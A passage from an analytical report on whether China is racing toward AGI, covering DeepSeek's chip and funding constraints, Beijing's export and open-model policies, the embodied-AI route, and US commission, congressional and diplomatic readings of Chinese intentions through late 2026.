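The last two rows come from the leaked remarks. Liang had to estimate the size of American models because their developers don't publish it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters include those that are inactive at any given moment, so the total is not comparable with his figure of 800 billion.

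### Low ambition or too few chips?

Low spending isn't good evidence of low ambition, because Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want. Epoch AI finds that China has plenty of energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

The leaked transcript supports this explanation. Liang says he would happily spend all the money from the funding round on chips within six months, but doubts that he could find enough at a reasonable price. He estimates that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, not counting the chips needed for research beforehand. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips, or 8 per cent of the Huawei total he estimated.

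Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, made a similar complaint at a conference on AGI in Beijing in January 2026. He said that American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to next-generation research, while his team needed most of its own just to serve customers. Bloomberg reported that he saw less than a 20 per cent chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs within three to five years.

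Money also limits Chinese companies. Zhang reports Liang as saying that they invest less capital than American ones, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funds on computing power. But Chinese investors have since offered more. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in another round. DeepSeek seems to have first sought outside money because it feared falling behind. The Information reported in June that Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had prompted DeepSeek to seek outside investors for the first time.

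So far, the leading companies seem to be held back by a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. The best test would be what they do when more chips become available. If the shortage is the main obstacle, they should buy the chips quickly and train much larger models, but if ambition is low, they should use the extra chips mostly to serve customers or leave their spending unchanged.

The government can influence who gets scarce chips, so their allocation offers a separate test of its ambition. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably send a large share to one or two laboratories. Yet Huawei sold more of its new chips to China's big internet companies than to DeepSeek, according to ChinaTalk. This is only moderate evidence against such a hurry, since the internet companies also train advanced models and Huawei may have chosen its buyers for commercial reasons.

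### Chinese chips or Nvidia's

When the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports to protect demand for domestic ones, Brookings reports. China's leaders thus put self-reliance ahead of easing the main shortage facing their AI companies. This is some of the strongest evidence against an urgent race to AGI, because a government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would let its best laboratories buy every advanced chip they could while it developed Chinese alternatives.

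Beijing has not completely cut its companies off from foreign chips. Liang says in the transcript that most of DeepSeek's chips had arrived in the previous month or two, and that nearly all the large orders still to come were for Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk reports another unconfirmed remark, that competitors need Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". If this is true, officials may be tolerating some foreign supply for the most advanced work.

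The import limits also make sense for a government that wants AGI eventually but expects it to take a long time. Washington could stop chip sales again, and Huawei needs customers to improve its products. Liang expects the software for Chinese chips to be good enough within a year, which would leave production capacity as the main problem. The limits are therefore strong evidence against a rush to AGI, but much weaker evidence against AGI as a distant goal.

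### The state's stake in DeepSeek

The Chinese government has bought a small stake in DeepSeek through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which joined the company's first funding round alongside Tencent, the battery maker CATL and others. It has not funded DeepSeek heavily, taken control of it or merged it with its rivals, although DeepSeek would be an obvious company to treat this way if Beijing were organising a race.

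By Zhang's figures, the state fund received less than roughly 7 per cent of DeepSeek. Investors valued the company at about 367.5 billion yuan before the round and added about 50 billion, making it worth about 417.5 billion. Liang supplied 20 billion of the new money, so the state fund and the other outside investors supplied about 30 billion and together received roughly 7 per cent of the company.

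Even a small stake can give officials information and influence, and the Party has other ways to pressure a company. Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", according to a partial translation by the consultancy Momentum Works. ChinaTalk doesn't take this literally and thinks he was probably assuring investors that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully.

Beijing has also left China's talent and chips spread across many companies. Liang complained that the United States has perhaps three companies building the main general-purpose models, while China has far too many doing the same. He expects three or four of the Chinese companies to survive, but the number is still growing. Osawa, in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that are now developing large language models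 from scratch. Competition may produce more new ideas, but a government pursuing AGI at all costs would probably have started to concentrate resources by now.

### Limits on researchers' travel

Restrictions on researchers better fit the view that China is racing to build AGI. A government that saw AGI as strategically decisive would try to keep its experts from emigrating or revealing secrets. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might disclose confidential information.

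Beijing's travel advice shows that it considers AI researchers important, but not what it wants them to build. A government would have reason to give such advice for any valuable technology, and officials reportedly also feared that the United States might detain executives and use them in negotiations. A ban on publishing research, or orders moving scientists from several companies into one secret project, would be stronger evidence of Beijing's aims.

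### Support for open-weight models

A government that expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage would be unlikely to let its rivals download its best models. Beijing supports open-source AI in its national plans, and Chinese companies continue to publish very capable models. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially, and Liang told investors that even the company's strongest models would probably be open.

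Companies have their own reasons to release free models, which attract users to whom they can then sell support or cloud services. Brookings finds that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face. Liang believes that DeepSeek can run its own models so cheaply that other companies would struggle to profit from offering them.

Openness also helps a country that is behind. Chinese developers can learn from each other's work without government coordination, and cheap models make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. These benefits would shrink if China took the lead. Current support for open models is therefore good evidence that Beijing does not regard today's models as decisive weapons, but it doesn't show what China would do with a model that could automate most AI research.

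### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models on computers abroad. Foreign customers could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

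The draft export rules exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. These rules are much milder than would be expected from a government that was close to AGI, or thought it was, which would probably keep its most advanced models secret and restrict foreign access to them.

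Beijing could still use the draft to restrict exports more tightly later. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials will therefore learn which companies are sending what abroad. If they later withdrew the exemption for open models or refused licences for the strongest ones, that would suggest Beijing had begun to see advanced AI as too valuable or too dangerous to share.

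## Could China be heading for AGI by a different route?

China's chip shortage and scattered funding are evidence against a Chinese race to AGI mainly if AGI will come from training ever larger language models. Many Chinese scientists expect to reach it partly through AI that learns from working in factories, robots and cities. If so, spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI could be the same project, and national plans to use AI in factories and clinics would be weak evidence that China isn't interested in AGI.

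William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have argued this in a series of studies. Hannas was previously the CIA's senior expert on analysing China from public material. He and Chang make the argument most fully in *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), where they write that practical AI and AGI are not competing choices because "the one entails the other".

### The search for AGI papers

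Their evidence begins with a 2023 CSET survey, *China's Cognitive AI Research*. Hannas, Chang and two colleagues wanted to check whether Chinese scientists who said they were working towards AGI were publishing research to match. They worked in roughly four steps:

1. They chose a dozen research areas that might make AI more general, including memory, common-sense reasoning, embodiment and chips modelled on neurons.
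2. They searched Chinese and English databases for papers by China-based scientists, mostly from 2018 to 2022.
3. They discarded thousands of routine papers on subjects such as self-driving cars.
4. They looked for more work by the authors of the best papers, and searched conference proceedings and institutes' websites.

This left 850 papers with more than 2,000 authors. Some of the most prolific were senior figures, such as Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. Peking University had 153 papers, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation 152 and Tsinghua University 139. The survey credits five Beijing institutions with 70 per cent of the papers, but it gets that figure by adding their separate totals. A paper with authors from two of the five would count twice, so the true share is probably lower.

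The survey is good evidence that capable scientists in China work on problems relevant to AGI, but much weaker evidence of a national goal. Many of the chosen subjects, such as computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), are ordinary parts of AI research. A similar search of American papers would probably find plenty too, but the survey doesn't make that comparison. And 850 papers in five years is a small number, given that US and Chinese researchers co-wrote 9,660 AI papers in 2021 alone, according to a Stanford count the survey cites.

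Hannas and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say their collection does not represent Chinese AI research as a whole, and that outsiders could not reproduce the expert judgements behind it. They also describe the research as leading to AGI "by design or default", a phrase that covers scientists who never set out to build it.

### Chinese doubts about language models

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, found that many Chinese AI scientists don't think language models are enough to reach AGI. Tang Jie of Z.ai, who has designed several language models, argues that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, sees three paths to AGI: models trained on huge amounts of data, embodied models and imitation of the brain. Zeng Yi at the Chinese Academy of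 Sciences wants to copy the structure of the brain.

Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is the harshest critic. He compares China's progress with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

The researchers also reviewed 63 papers and picked out 24 that dealt with language models' weaknesses. However, several of the 24 are about improving the models, for example through more efficient fine-tuning or better prompts, so scientists who criticize language models may still expect to build on them.

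Hannas and colleagues warn that American companies have created a "monoculture" by betting almost everything on language models, while China supports several approaches. Nobody knows how much China spends on the alternatives, but Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that they might receive 30 to 40 per cent of government spending on AGI. He based this estimate on the number of funding items in official documents, so a small grant could count as much as a large one.

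### Wuhan as a training ground

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes Wuhan, an industrial and university city on the Yangtze, as the test bed for this approach. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. In November 2022 a new institute led by Peking University, with Zhu as chief scientist, set out to build a "large-scale social simulator".

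The simulator is a virtual society with millions of artificial inhabitants. It combines data on individuals, groups and public services, and officials could use it to test a policy before trying it on real people. In October 2024, when version 1.0 was ready, Zhu said it could also give early warnings and monitor population movements.

Hannas and colleagues think the AI will learn from the people and businesses it serves, become more general, and then serve them better. They also expect it to follow the Party's values, because Zhu wants built-in values to guide what AI explores and learns.

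There is little evidence that Wuhan's ambitious projects with AGI in their names are producing AGI. Zhu mostly describes the simulator as a tool for government, and the study contains no measurements showing that it has made any AI more generally capable. The city's main AI computing centre reported serving 300 companies in September 2024, but its capacity was only 0.4 EFLOPS, compared with about 125 for Hohhot's data centres in 2026.

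The evidence for a national rollout is also thin. It includes one institute's slogan about "serving the whole country" and a state science fund's call for research on simulations with many agents. The passage quoted from that call doesn't mention Wuhan.

### The embodied closed loop

Zilan Qian's 2026 account covers more companies and scientists, and explains how the route is supposed to work. In the version that Qian takes from Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, developers first build a "brain" and then give it hands and feet. Suppose a robot is learning to wash dishes:

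1. It takes in several kinds of input, such as images, sound and touch as well as language.
2. It predicts what will happen if it acts, for example if it grips a wet cup more tightly. This is the job of a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond before the system does anything, as Chang (2026) explains in *What are AI ‘world models’*.
3. It picks up the cup.
4. The result goes back into training. If the cup slips, the model changes to make better predictions next time.

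The world model in this loop searches through possible states of the world, whereas today's reasoning models mostly search through possible steps in language. The loop also has a more ambitious goal than the industrial data loop, which uses factory data to improve specialised models. Enough experience of different places and tasks is supposed to produce general intelligence.

Qian finds versions of this idea among some of China's most influential AI scientists and executives.

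| Who | Position | Version of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo | Head of Tsinghua's AI institute | AI first interacts with people through language, then with virtual worlds, and finally with the physical world |
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award winner | AI needs a body to understand the physical world, but large models remain the foundation |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Lab | Learning through physical interaction is the last stage before AGI |
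| Wang Zhongyuan | Director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Interacting with people in the real world is the key ability |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Founding dean of a Tsinghua AI institute | A biological stage follows the embodied one |
| Eddie Wu | Chief executive of Alibaba | Stored data contain only what people have already expressed, so AI needs feedback from the world |

Companies are building parts of the loop. Alibaba and Ant Group have released "brains" for robots, and local governments fund training camps where hundreds of robots practise tasks, often with a person controlling them remotely. Qian wrote that DeepSeek showed no clear interest in robots, but that has since changed. According to Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026), DeepSeek was recruiting a researcher in December 2026 whose work would include robot control, and DeepSeek wrote on its careers page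 that AGI would never stop at text.

Having data, models and infrastructure doesn't guarantee that they can form a loop in real-world use. The chief scientist of the robot maker AgiBot considers this the central problem (KrASIA's *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs*).

### From the laboratory to the Politburo

Qian sees Zheng Nanning's lecture to the Politburo in April 2025 as the clearest sign that these ideas have influence. Zheng expects AGI to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust as they change. Three months after the lecture, he told China's main AI conference that an AI system should break a broad goal into tasks, act, and use the results to keep improving.

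The public summary doesn't show whether he discussed AGI with the Politburo. It mentions only that he explained the topic and "put forth suggestions for work" (CSET's translation). He had covered "Machine Behavior and Embodied Intelligence" in a 2023 talk.

Specialists disagree about how much influence a lecturer has. In DigiChina's forum on the event, Paul Triolo calls the sessions important opportunities for experts to inform senior leaders. ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor thinks lecturers are chosen to say what Xi already expects. The timing supports the second view in this case, because Premier Li Qiang had already put embodied AI in the government work report in March. Zheng's invitation may therefore be a sign that the leadership already liked his ideas, but it isn't evidence that he introduced them.

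Qian also sees similarities between the 15th Five-Year Plan and the scientists' earlier ideas. Ya-Qin Zhang had spoken about swarms of agents producing collective intelligence, and Zhou had proposed combining general and specialist models.

The wording could also have come through the bureaucracy. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) notes that the Beijing city government promised in May 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", including embodied and brain-inspired systems. In June 2025 the industry ministry called for coordinating general and industry-specific models. The scientists probably influenced some of these documents, but by 2026 planners could have taken the phrases from other officials.

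### A national goal, or many local ones?

Johnson thinks AGI is a top-priority project in an increasingly centralised system. Qian describes a movement from below, in which scientists fit their ambitions into what the government already wants. Her account fits the evidence better, because Beijing has left money and chips spread across many companies.

The government's reasons for supporting robots are also mostly practical. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists a sluggish economy and an ageing population among the problems embodied AI could help with, and says only that leadership in the field could "in theory" put China ahead in a race to AGI. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) takes the opposite view to Johnson's, arguing that China's AI strategy is about long-term development.

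Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, made a similar argument, praising China for putting AI to practical use while American companies fixated on AGI. CSET agreed that China is ahead in everyday use but said it has not given up state-sponsored work on AGI. This is fair, since local governments and science funds do pay for such work. But paying for some AGI research is a much smaller commitment than organising the economy around it.

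### Relabelled research

The way projects are labelled makes it harder to tell how large China's commitment to AGI is. Qian says state-backed laboratories are "creatively interpreting" the AI+ initiative to justify research aimed at AGI. A laboratory can present a project on AI agents as support for industry, and one on AI scientists as a way to speed up discovery. In those cases official documents would understate China's interest in AGI.

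Relabelling can also exaggerate China's interest in AGI. Johnson counts two "general artificial intelligence" competitions as signs of a growing AGI agenda, one in Inner Mongolia with more than 120 companies and one in Anhui with more than 300 teams. Both were competitions for AI applications, and Anhui offered subsidies to winning projects that located there. Companies with ordinary products had good reason to enter, whatever the organisers called the competition.

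One reader of Qian's article objected that AGI is mostly a buzzword in China and that few employees of the companies that talk about it know what it means. Someone, apparently Qian, replied on ChinaTalk that most employees may not see their work as connected with AGI, but doubted that most employees of American AI companies are different. In both countries, a few ambitious people at the top may matter more.

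Practical work can also fund AGI research while still being described as practical. Hannas and colleagues describe a Chinese brain-research plan in which income from medical treatments supports work on advanced AI. A project's tests are a better guide to its purpose than its title. A laboratory trying only to help a factory will test its robot on that factory's parts, while one aiming for general intelligence has to test it on unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places.

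### Can the route work?

In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues thought language models might be adequate for cover letters and travel itineraries but had no real "reasoning engine". By 2026, Chinese researchers were using them to run experiments and invent AI designs that beat human ones. This weakens the criticism that language models are a dead end, though it doesn't prove that they will reach AGI without bodies.

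Robots are progressing more slowly than language models. *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that speakers at Beijing's World Robot Conference blamed scarce data, small models and fragmented technology. In *China's robot firms' lament*, Chen (2026) reports that experts in Shanghai also said robot companies lacked data and a good "brain". One Shanghai centre aimed to collect 10 million records of physical actions by the end of 2025, whereas language models learn from trillions of tokens. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one record can hold a lot of information, but the gap suggests that much work remains.

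The two routes also overlap. Most embodied systems are built on language models, as the founder of the Chinese company Robot Era acknowledges while arguing for world models (闫, 2026, *Robot Era founder backs world models as embodied AI race heats up*). Better language models could therefore speed up progress in robotics. Another ChinaTalk reader suggests they might also make robots unnecessary for AGI, if AI can learn enough from simulations and software tools.

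Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment alone won't automatically lead to AGI. They also say it is hard to know how much of the research will bring AGI closer and how much will just make better robots.

### An excuse for having too few chips?

China has many factories and few advanced chips, so it has an obvious motive to believe that AGI depends on factories. Qian accepts that the chip shortage helped shape this theory, but thinks scientific conviction and the government's interest in practical uses did too. She points out that American companies, which have plenty of chips and less manufacturing, have just as much motive to believe that AGI depends on chips.

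The idea is older than the shortage. Zhang Bo began studying embodied AI in the 1980s. Almost a year before the first major US chip controls, Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, described a state-backed plan to make breakthroughs by modelling human cognition. Zhu's Beijing institute and the first Wuhan project also predate the controls. But most of the government plans for embodied AI that CSET lists date from 2023 or later, so the shortage may help explain why officials became interested. ChatGPT was released just after the controls, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the shortage.

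This route doesn't avoid the chip problem either. China's humanoid robot industry depends on Nvidia's chips and software, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. Training a robot's "brain" on video and other sensor data also takes computing power, so a severe shortage would slow this route.

### What would be different

If AGI depends on physical experience, China's progress towards it would probably be slower than in a software race and spread across many companies and cities. A software agent can run thousands of experiments at once, while a real robot has to carry out each one in real time. Once one robot has learned a skill, however, developers can copy it to others. China's large manufacturing base would be a direct advantage in AI research, and ordinary sales of robots could contribute to AGI without a government order or a secret laboratory.

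Analysts watching for a software race would look for giant training clusters and talk of recursive self-improvement, so they could miss this route. They could also miss some software self-improvement if it is described under another name. Qian describes a state-backed Shanghai laboratory whose system records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The laboratory called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and linked it to AI+ targets, but did not use the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement.

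Robot sales alone would be poor evidence of progress towards AGI, because a general model would learn very little from a million robots repeating the same movements. It would be more significant if experience in one job made robots noticeably better at unrelated ones. The loop would also grow faster if companies pooled their data. Beijing's robot innovation centre has built a shared dataset and wants one "brain" to run on many machines, but Chinese manufacturers have been reluctant to share their factory know-how.

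## How has the US government read China's priorities?

US officials mostly agree that China wants to lead the world in AI, but they disagree about what kind of lead. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a crash programme to beat China to AGI. By late 2026 the same commission and two House committees were focusing more on American companies' growing use of cheap Chinese models.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

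Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The commission can only advise, but Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a commentary from November 2024, calls it well respected in Washington. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, a law firm's summary, describes the commission's stance on China as generally hardline.

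*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the report's first recommendation. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of a supplier's other work.

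Commissioners argued that China saw AI as a way to strengthen its economy and leapfrog the United States militarily. They offered a lot of evidence for that, but very little of it concerned AGI.

| Evidence in the chapter | What it supports | Bearing on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2017 goal of leading in AI by 2030 | A wish to lead in theory, technology and applications | Slight, since leadership could take many forms |
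| The launch of AI+ in March 2024 | A push to spread AI through the economy | Slight, and it suggests other priorities |
| More than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014 | Self-reliance | Useful for AGI, but also for phones, cars and weapons |
| About 50 companies developing AI models by June 2024 | A large and competitive industry | Suggests that resources were scattered |
| 119 AI-related military contracts from 2020 | Demand for drones, intelligence analysis and other specific tools | Almost none |
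| The atomic bomb project that succeeded in 1964 | China's ability to organise a crash programme | Shows that China could attempt one, not that it had |

Some of the chapter's other evidence fits poorly with a race to AGI. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. Regulators made developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were "safe", politically and otherwise. The commission also found that the United States led in most of the things needed for advanced AI, and cited a study that found China was struggling to spread AI through its universities and industries.

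### Critics and a commissioner's defence

On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched it for proof that China was racing. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, he wrote that the 793 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation that the United States build it.

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He argued that the countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is a reason to worry about losing a race, but it isn't evidence that China had entered one. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military. He did not reply when Lovely asked him for comment.

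Lovely also criticised the commission's definition of AGI. The definition covers systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, but also requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part matches the usual meaning of AGI, while the second is close to superintelligence. Congress would have had trouble deciding when such a project had succeeded.

Lovely's best evidence from China is the 2017 plan's target of a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. He converts this to about $190 billion and compares it with a forecast of $827 billion for the global AI market that year. At the exchange rate the commission used, 1 trillion yuan is about $138 billion, or a sixth of the forecast. Planners who expected AI to replace most mental work would presumably have expected a far larger industry. But the target dates from 2017, so it is weak evidence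 of what leaders wanted after ChatGPT.

The writer Gwern added to Lovely's article a second-hand report of a trip to Beijing and Shanghai by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long talked up Chinese science. Hsu met investors, officials and researchers, and found no interest in an AI arms race. The people he met were confident that China could copy any important American breakthrough within a few years and make more money from it than the Americans would. Hsu's impressions predate DeepSeek's R1 and the change of tone in 2026, but they were better evidence about Chinese attitudes in 2024 than anything the commission offered on AGI.

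Lovely did not rule out that China was racing. There might also have been secret evidence, though Helberg did not refer to any. Commissioners could have defended the programme even if China was not racing, by arguing that AGI was close and that America would benefit from having it first. They would then have needed evidence about AI rather than about China.

### Leadership by 2030

Other parts of the government described China's aim more broadly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged in its *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The intelligence agencies also expected the Chinese military to use language models for deception and fake news. The public version gives no sources for these claims, so outsiders can't tell whether the judgements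 rest on secret information or mainly on published plans.

The 2030 date matches the one in the State Council's 2017 plan. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) says the plan comes up in practically every congressional briefing on China's AI ambitions. That is a lot to infer from one sentence in a nine-year-old plan, which some of its translators considered closer to a wish list. China wants to lead, but the 2030 goal doesn't show whether it wants the most capable models, the most widely used ones or the largest industry.

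The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 also treats AI as a race, like the space race. It says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the main economic and military benefits. The plan recommends exporting American chips, models and software to allies, closing gaps in chip export controls, and opposing Chinese influence in standards bodies. It also calls for officials to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

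The Action Plan treats China mainly as a competitor for customers, standards and influence. It also identifies slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck for American AI, a concern that would fit easily into a State Council document. "Winning the race" in American policy therefore doesn't always mean reaching AGI first. VandeHei describes American thinking as a belief that the first nation to reach superintelligence "wins everything", which fits the 2024 recommendation better than the Action Plan.

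Some former officials rejected the view that China was in an AI race, including Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a national commission on AI and security, and Jack Shanahan, who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Their experience gives their view weight, but it doesn't establish what China's leaders intend.

### The commission looks at factories and data

A year after the AGI recommendation, the commission's main technology proposal was a large national effort on quantum technology, intended to keep the United States ahead in both quantum and AI (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). Commissioners still expected the leader in these fields to gain an enormous advantage.

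In March 2026 the commission published *Two Loops*, in which Luong, a commission analyst, offered a different theory of how China might win. In her account, China was using cheap open models and data from its factories to spread AI widely and improve it constantly, while American laboratories were betting on larger models and more computing power. China's approach, as she described it, did not depend on a single breakthrough.

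Luong's figures show how different the two approaches had become. In 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, although another estimate put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. The American company xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

She leaves open whether China prefers its approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips. The answer will probably stay unclear until Chinese companies can buy as many chips as they want.

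Export controls can slow the training of frontier models, but Luong finds them poorly suited to stopping China from collecting industrial data. An American crash programme for AGI wouldn't address China's data advantage either, unless AGI arrived soon enough to make the data unimportant.

Commissioners expanded on the point about data in August 2026. Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of a Reuters story, reports that they believed China was treating data as a strategic national asset. They argued that American companies had used nearly all the training text on the open internet, while China was gathering business and physical data that nobody could copy from websites. The commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, said its most important recommendation was for Congress to write a national data strategy.

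### The November 2026 report

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026. One of the report's two technology chapters covers China's use of data. The other covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from the silicon wafers used to make chips to the weights of finished models. Xi asked for something close to this in April 2025.

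Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the report's 30 recommendations. Three of them show how the commission's concerns had changed:

- Chinese open-weight models would need independent security assessments and time-limited permission for certain uses in the United States, including critical infrastructure, national security and sensitive personal data. Companies would also have to disclose more about where their models came from.
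- Companies selling advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed, including capacity for advanced memory and packaging.
- A "US Data Initiative" would coordinate how the federal government manages its data and identify which data count as assets.

These proposals would make sense even if China had no interest in AGI. A power company might reasonably want a security check on a Chinese model, and American AI developers might need the same scarce memory chips as Chinese developers. The commission's priorities had moved towards security, supply and data, but its members may still have believed that China was racing to AGI.

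### Congress and the fear of dependence

Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation. The Select Committee titled its press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). In the report, the committees describe the release of Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They write that state policy and money support this strategy, and that China has already begun to profit from it.

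The committees' chairmen compare Chinese AI with Huawei's telecoms equipment. In 2012 a House committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. The chairmen fear that Chinese AI models will also become part of important systems before Washington understands the risk.

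There is good evidence that Chinese models are popular. VandeHei reports that in September 2026 Chinese firms had made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The evidence of a plan to create dependence is weaker. Beijing supports open-source AI, but companies also have commercial reasons to release free models, and Luong attributes Chinese models' low prices partly to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software.

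The comparison with Huawei also has limits, because a carrier has to send engineers to replace equipment on its towers, while a company can sometimes switch AI models by changing a few lines of code. Switching is harder if the company has trained the model on its own data or built many products around it. The committees' concern that use of Chinese models is hard to track therefore seems better founded than their claim about addiction.

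The committees also conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had made a similar claim at an April hearing, saying that Chinese companies were buying what they legally could and stealing the rest, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. This view of China as a country trying to keep up is hard to reconcile with the idea that it might soon win a race to AGI through its own research.

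The committees recommend building a competitive American open-weight model, finding out which Chinese models American organisations use, sharing information on threats, punishing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. The first recommendation is in some ways the opposite of a secret crash programme, because anyone, including China, could download the model.

### The talks of September and November 2026

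The Trump administration also negotiated with China about AI, and after a summit in September 2026 it announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for the two governments to use in AI incidents. Axios's headline, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), presents superintelligence as the focus of the agreement. An incident channel would also be useful for much less advanced systems, for example if an AI agent from one country broke into a network in the other.

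Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Three accounts of what they agreed differ in important ways:

| Whose account | What the two sides agreed or supported | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Some "joint guardrails" on AI | What they would restrict, and who would check |
| China's government | Keeping AI "always under human control" | Which systems this covers, and what counts as control |
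| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Whether a person must approve each decision |

Catherine Thorbecke describes the first two accounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and Voice of America reported the third. No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement that Bessent described.

The accounts are compatible, but Bessent's would commit the two governments to the most. China's language repeats what Xi had said at the Shanghai AI conference in July, so Beijing gave up little by using it. A promise to keep people involved in every military decision would be harder for the People's Liberation Army, where some senior officers want AI to automate decisions in real time. There is no written commitment, which may be because Bessent overstated the agreement, or because China accepted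 the idea but did not want to publish it.

It is hard to infer from these talks how the administration reads China. A government that thinks its rival is racing has reason to seek guardrails, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, but so does one that thinks its rival shares its fear of losing control.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the Commerce Department issued the most important technology controls of Trump's second term days before he left for Shenzhen. The rule closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

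Officials disagreed on how strict to be. Commerce had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, for months while Bessent and others pressed it to act. It imposed them on 23 November, after leaks about the case caused a scandal. Within the same few weeks, the US government was offering China talks, enforcing some controls late and writing stricter ones.

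### Thin access to decision-makers

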